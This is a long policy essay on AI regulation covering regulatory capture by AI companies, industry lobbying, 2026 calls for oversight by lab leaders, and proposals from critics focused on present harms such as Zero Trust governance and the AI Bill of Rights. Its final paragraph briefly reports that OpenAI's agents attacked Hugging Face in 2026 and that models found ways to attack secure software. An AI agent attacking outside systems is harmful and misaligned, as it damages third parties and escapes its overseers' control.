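Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. Their sample was small and not random. The table of channels may have prompted some answers, and the counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how far it changed any law. They also looked only for harmful influence, and only in the United States, before it had any frontier AI law to enforce.

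The interviews give more support to the charge that shared expertise and funding narrowed the debate. Companies can fund people who already agree with them, so they do not have to pay anyone to change their mind. One researcher recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at a conference on fairness in computing how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had. Wei and colleagues themselves thank Anderljung for conversations or feedback, which is harmless but shows how small the field is.

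Companies also have more contact with policymakers than other groups do. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. That year, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), used news coverage instead of interviews. The researchers searched articles about large AI events for signs of capture and found 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. One of the most common arguments they found was that regulation stifles innovation. News articles cover only the influence that reporters notice, and the researchers had to judge what counted as capture. Still, both studies suggest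 that companies push for lighter rules more often than for heavier ones.

### What the authors said about it

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal risks regulatory capture. Because much of the expertise is inside private companies, they warn that rules could be "biased towards pro-industry positions, to the detriment of society". They propose staffing measures for regulators, such as a waiting period before officials may join a company they regulated, and want detailed input from academia and civil society before implementation begins. They also want governments to have the power to stop abuses of market dominance.

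Jess Whittlestone, one of the first six authors, wrote in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's post *Paper launch*, published the same day as the paper, that companies have relevant knowledge but "a clear conflict of interest when it comes to setting the details" of regulation. She wanted institutions that could "limit and challenge the influence of private interests". She thought some form of licensing would probably be needed, and that it should come with competition rules. She also wanted developers to be liable for some harms even when they had met every condition of their licence, so that the conditions would not become a "tick box" exercise.

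These replies show that the authors saw the problem, but not that they avoided it, since people can describe a bias accurately and still have it. However, Whittlestone's remedies would burden the leading companies somewhat, and she published them under her own name.

### Did the paper ask too little?

Some readers thought the paper was too soft on the companies. One early online reviewer, who worried about human extinction, called its proposals unambitious and said it suggested licensing only half-heartedly. The reviewer also objected that it did not say when a developer should have to stop a training run. The reviewer found the passage on barring companies from the market especially weak, because its example is a company that has already caused billions of dollars in damage and ignored repeated instructions.

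Anderljung replied that he thought governments would need something like licences or advance approval for release, and ideally for training particularly risky models too. He favoured the "more intense versions" of what the paper proposed. He said that papers with many co-authors often end up with weaker recommendations, but he thought a broad coalition was worth it. He added that loud calls from industry for regulation can be counterproductive, because people may suspect ulterior motives. Justin Bullock, a co-author, said that the group had been looking for points of agreement on useful next steps, not for ambitious new tools.

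This is the best evidence that the mix of authors affected the paper, and it suggests that the effect was to weaken the proposed rules. It does not show that the company authors were responsible, because twenty-four academics might also have disagreed about licensing and settled on calling it "an option". Only the drafts or a participant's account could show who asked for which change.

### What the companies did

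A company's conduct is a better test of bias than its public statements, and OpenAI's conduct in Brussels is the most awkward case for the company. Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), published about two weeks before the July paper, reported that OpenAI had worked to weaken the AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. In a document sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), this position matched that of Microsoft and Google, which wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, not on those that build general-purpose models.

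Several of the changes OpenAI proposed to the EU's AI Act later appeared in the version the European Parliament approved in June 2023. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an advocacy group, said OpenAI "got what they asked for", according to International Business Times. The overlap does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes, since others had asked for similar ones. OpenAI said it had given officials an overview of how it released systems like GPT-3 safely.

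OpenAI's position in 2022 was almost the opposite of the July paper's, which puts duties on whoever builds the model. But OpenAI could consistently oppose heavy duties on the products it was selling and welcome them for products it had not yet built, because the July paper's strictest duties were for future models and GPT-3 would have been exempt. This fits the charge of diversion, but it is also what OpenAI would do if it honestly thought that GPT-3 was safe and that its successors might not be.

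A second test came in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue over severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

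The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the leaders and hardly any start-ups. A company that wanted a barrier against small rivals had little to gain from it, so OpenAI's opposition is weak evidence about whether it would have liked a different law that did create one. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Anthropic had published the kind of safety framework that SB 53 requires since 2023, so it gave up little by endorsing the bill. Its endorsement fits the former staffer's account of companies that want their own practices made compulsory.

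### The calls for limits in 2026

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published plans for outside oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares them:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day.
- Hassabis preferred a body that industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. It would start with voluntary reviews.
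- Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies.

All three plans would be easier for these companies to comply with than for start-ups and open developers.

On 30 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further and all called for strict limits, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. According to the text of their column in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei suggested mandatory risk assessments and audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

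David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and objected that the costs would fall on smaller developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that slowing the whole industry would protect the companies already in front. It adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A payment that large is a good reason to ask who else will check the results, regardless of why Anthropic hired the firm.

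Amodei wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its releases and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. In a close race, such delays give rivals time to catch up, so they are better evidence of real concern than an essay is. They are not conclusive, because a company might also delay training for technical reasons or to improve its reputation.

Altman's statements are harder to reconcile. He suggested licences in 2023 and called approval before release "disastrous" in 2025. According to the L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), in October 2026 he advocated a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. His memo on shared limits followed less than two months later. He may have changed his mind as the technology and the incidents changed. The L.A. Times columnist's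 simpler explanation is that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they design it.

### Why a position does not reveal a motive

Suppose a senator thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere about safety or to want only to hold back its rivals. She expects a sincere company to support a licensing bill 80 per cent of the time and a self-interested one to support it 60 per cent of the time, since the bill would burden others too. If the company announces its support, her estimate that it is sincere should rise only from 50 to 57 per cent.

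A company's support for a clause is stronger evidence of sincerity if the clause would cost it more than its competitors. If half of sincere companies would back such a clause and only a tenth of self-interested ones would, an observer who initially thought the company 50 per cent likely to be sincere should raise her estimate to 83 per cent. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why support for a rule that suits the company is weak evidence, since self-interested companies would be likely to support it too.

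A company's motives for opposing regulation are as hard to judge as its motives for supporting it. A company that fights a bill may want to avoid the duties the bill would impose, or may sincerely believe that a patchwork of state laws would make nobody safer. People within a company also have different aims. Leung and O'Keefe may have believed everything they wrote in the July paper while their employer's lobbyists wanted something else from Brussels. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed similarly said that other people with more self-interested goals can co-opt a sincere position.

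Lawmakers would learn more from companies' private documents than from their public statements. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. OpenAI's document on the AI Act became public only after TIME obtained it through freedom-of-information requests. One interviewee suggested making lawmakers and officials disclose their meetings with lobbyists, but expected this to have little effect.

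## What did critics who put present harms first propose instead?

The critics who put present harms first also wanted governments to regulate AI companies, and some asked for stricter rules than Anderljung and colleagues did. But they focused on people AI systems had already hurt, and wanted governments to deal with those systems before planning for future ones.

### The harms they started from

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that AI's present harms should come first in a 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They also cite routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft through management software. In their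 view, building the models hurts people too. Companies take the work of artists and authors without paying, and hire contractors to label disturbing material so that models learn to avoid it. Some employers lay off staff and rehire them for less money to correct the software's output.

Hanna and Bender want policymakers to rely on independent, peer-reviewed research, including social science. They point out that nobody could check some of OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 because the company would not describe its training data. That complaint is also a good argument for the outside testing that the July paper proposes.

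Bender had made a similar case in March 2023 with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others, her co-authors on a well-known 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, "Stochastic Parrots". The Future of Life Institute had cited that paper in its call for a pause. Three days later, in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the co-authors objected that the call addressed none of three continuing harms:

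- the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft";
- a flood of synthetic media that repeats old prejudices and makes reliable information harder to find;
- the concentration of power in a few hands.

They agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media. They also wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for what their models produce. They wanted migrants, gig workers, artists and the contractors who filter models' outputs to have a say in those laws. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

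On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union federations from Britain, the United States and Europe. They complained that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Cantwell-Corn (2023) quotes their examples of these effects in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*: losing your job to an algorithm, being "unfairly profiled for a loan" because of your postcode, and "discredited predictive policing".

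The letter's signatories asked for representation in policy discussions and did not propose a particular law. They did not dismiss future risks, and argued that solving present problems would lay the foundations for managing later ones. This is plausible for institutions, since a regulator that already audits hiring software has inspectors and legal powers, but less so for technical knowledge, because those inspectors would not have learned how to test whether a model can help someone make a virus.

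### Zero Trust AI Governance

The *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* contains a much more detailed programme. Accountable Tech, an American campaign group, released it with the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) on 10 August 2023, five weeks after the July paper. The three groups thought companies were calling for new agencies and talking about extinction partly to delay rules on the products they already sold.

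Their first principle was to enforce existing laws immediately. American laws against discrimination in lending, housing, employment and voting apply whether a person or a program discriminates. The FTC has already made companies delete algorithms that they trained on improperly obtained data, and losing a product can hurt a company far more than a fine. The groups also wanted officials to support people who sue AI companies, and to make clear that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect generative AI.

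Officials could start enforcing existing law without waiting for Congress. But enforcement usually follows an injury, so it would do little to prevent the rare, very large harms described in the July paper.

The second principle is to replace complicated procedures with clear prohibitions. The groups would ban:

- emotion recognition, and the use of biometric data to infer people's psychological states;
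- predictive policing;
- facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public spaces;
- social scoring;
- fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers.

An inspector can enforce a ban by showing that a company uses the practice, without having to measure the harm it does. But a ban also stops good uses, such as searching camera footage for a missing child.

The groups would also ban advertising based on surveillance and most secondary uses of personal data. They would bar dominant cloud companies from owning or holding a stake in large commercial AI products. Microsoft would have to give up its interest in OpenAI, and Google would have to separate its models from its cloud business. This would change the structure of the industry more than anything in the July paper. The groups cite American precedents in railways, banking and telecommunications.

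Under the third principle, companies would have to prove at each stage that their systems are not harmful. Before release, they would document the harms they could reasonably foresee and what they had done about them, and show that the product works as advertised. Regulators could demand further tests or changes before approving it. After release, companies would assess the product's effects on civil rights and privacy every year, and independent auditors with full access to the API and data would check their work.

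Requiring approval before release is a form of licensing, though the groups say they are not necessarily asking for an "FDA for AI". Their proposal would cover automated decision systems as well as large models, so the objections to licensing a handful of frontier models, such as the shortage of staff and the difficulty of writing criteria, apply more strongly to it. For example, if companies submitted 5,000 systems a year and each took one specialist two weeks to review, the regulator would need more than 200 specialists for the reviews alone.

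Evidence about common harms is easier to collect than evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose testers send a hiring tool 2,000 invented applications from men and 2,000 equally good ones from women, and it accepts 600 of the men and 420 of the women. The gap is 9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 12. A test of similar size cannot show how often a model would help somebody cause a pandemic.

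### The AI Bill of Rights

The three groups adopted the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a minimum for every system. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published the Blueprint in October 2022, and it has no legal force. It describes five protections: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated systems.

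A job applicant rejected by a program would learn that a program was involved, get an explanation and be able to ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The July paper proposes no such rights for her, because the duties it sets out are between developers and the government.

| | July paper | Zero Trust | AI Bill of Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | A foundation model that could have severely dangerous capabilities | A banned practice, or plans to deploy a large model or automated decision system | An automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services |
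| Whom it protects | The public, from large-scale harm | Workers, consumers, people who face discrimination, and smaller competitors | The individuals and communities a system affects |
| Who has to prove what | The developer proves compliance to get a licence; under a supervisory authority, officials may have to prove a violation | The company proves that its system is not harmful | Companies and agencies should show that systems are safe, but no one can enforce this |
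| Testing before release | For dangerous capabilities and controllability | For foreseeable harms, legal compliance and performance | For safety, effectiveness and discrimination |
| Outside checks | Experts examine the model and the developer's assessment | Independent auditors check the company every year | Independent evaluators check the system |

The July paper and Zero Trust are close enough on testing before release and outside audits that one law could require both sets of tests. A developer could test whether a chatbot helps with pathogens and whether the same chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in poor English. The three groups are more suspicious of auditors, however, and reject systems that rely mainly on audits, especially when the company audits itself or hires the auditor.

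### Does talk of extreme risk crowd out present harms?

Many of these critics also claim that talk of catastrophe takes attention, time or money away from harms that are already happening. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break this argument into causal steps and find several of them doubtful. For instance, fear of extinction might have increased investment in AI, but ChatGPT could easily have caused both the fear and the investment. They accept that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

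The best evidence concerns public attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

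Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read different content in a similar tone. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing different kinds of harm, how likely each kind was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

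The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

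One result in the second study does fit the distraction claim. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, that many tests would produce about three or four false positives even if no effect were real. After they corrected for this, the result was just short of significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

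These experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines. Participants could rate every harm as serious, but a parliament that spends a week on one bill cannot spend that week on another. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more carefully in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

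Present harms may even be the better way for campaigners to get attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public about AI, so they were looking for effective messages.

The Bletchley summit is the critics' best example of extreme risks taking legislative and diplomatic time away from present harms. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt mainly with extreme dangers, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The British government replied that existing national and international processes were better suited to those subjects. One topic can fill a summit more easily than a law. Executive Order 14110, which President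 Biden signed two days before the summit, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as reports on very large models. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, restricts several other practices on the Zero Trust list, and puts duties on the developers of the largest models.

These examples show that lawmakers can do both, but they don't show what lawmakers would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords also said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although it would not rule out catastrophic risks.

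There is less evidence on funding. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after $1 million over three years in 2021, so its yearly support rose by about two thirds while extinction risk was in the news. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms. These grants are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but they might have been larger without the attention to extinction, and they don't show what companies fund or which researchers universities hire.

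### The replies

Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules for frontier AI to "complement and bolster" urgent action on current risks. They also suggested using versions of their safety standards for current models, and wanted governments to pioneer better testing in fields such as health care, finance and hiring. This reply is fair but limited. They gave frontier models a detailed plan and current harms a few sentences, so a legislator who read only their paper would learn much less about how to help the rejected job applicant than about how to regulate frontier models.

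Another reply is that the division into two camps is partly a caricature. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about losing control of AI support many of the same policies, and that neither group trusts companies to act responsibly on their own. Many others, such as open-source developers and security specialists, fit neither camp. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also misleading, since discrimination will not end soon and an uncontrollable AI might not be far off.

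Bristow and colleagues still find real disagreements. One is about probability. Many people in the first camp think that an AI beyond human control is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, relies on the principle that a worse disaster has to be less likely before anyone can safely ignore it. A disaster that would kill 10 million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year if its yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, but only one death in a thousand years if the chance is 1 in 10 billion. People whose estimates differ this much will disagree about priorities.

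The other disagreement is about fairness, and better forecasts would not settle it. Someone may give extra weight to harms that fall on people who are already poor or mistreated, even when another danger has a higher expected toll.

Seth Lazar defends work on future systems in his 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He thinks it is most useful when a technology advances fast, can spread soon after its discovery, could turn out very well or very badly, and is still open to influence. His best example comes from the critics' own field, where researchers showed early that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities. Lazar argues that their warnings are one reason the harm has been smaller than people feared, but he does not measure how much harm they prevented. Those researchers could also test for bias in systems that already existed, so the example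 supports short-term forecasts better than forecasts about systems that nobody has built.

Lazar calls the idea that attention is zero-sum "wrong on every level". He then says that whether one cause takes attention from another is an empirical matter, which is a reason to investigate the claim rather than reject it in advance.

### The critics' case in 2025 and 2026

The critics' proposals have become more specific. Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, argue on behalf of EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America that "AI" covers too many technologies for one set of rules. They compare this to regulating children's bicycles and commercial aircraft together because both are vehicles. They want lawmakers to name a technology, a setting or a harm, and they offer three examples:

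- make it a crime to create or distribute sexual deepfakes of people without their consent;
- require developers to test automated decision systems for accuracy and bias before anyone sells or uses them;
- ban chatbots from conducting therapy.

Many states had already adopted laws of the first kind, and in May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing such images. When Congress passed this law against a present harm, it had not enacted the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework.

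House Republicans also tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI at all. Williams and Winters report that the proposal failed after lawmakers, public interest groups and the public objected. It would have threatened state laws on hiring software and on frontier models, so both camps had a reason to oppose it.

Some of the critics' 2023 claims about the technology now look wrong. Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toy, and denied that the models could reason. Models have since found ways to attack well-protected software and helped people without scientific training write feasible laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The harms the critics listed remain, but there are now others. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so even a government that dealt only with harms that had already happened would have a reason to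 regulate frontier models.
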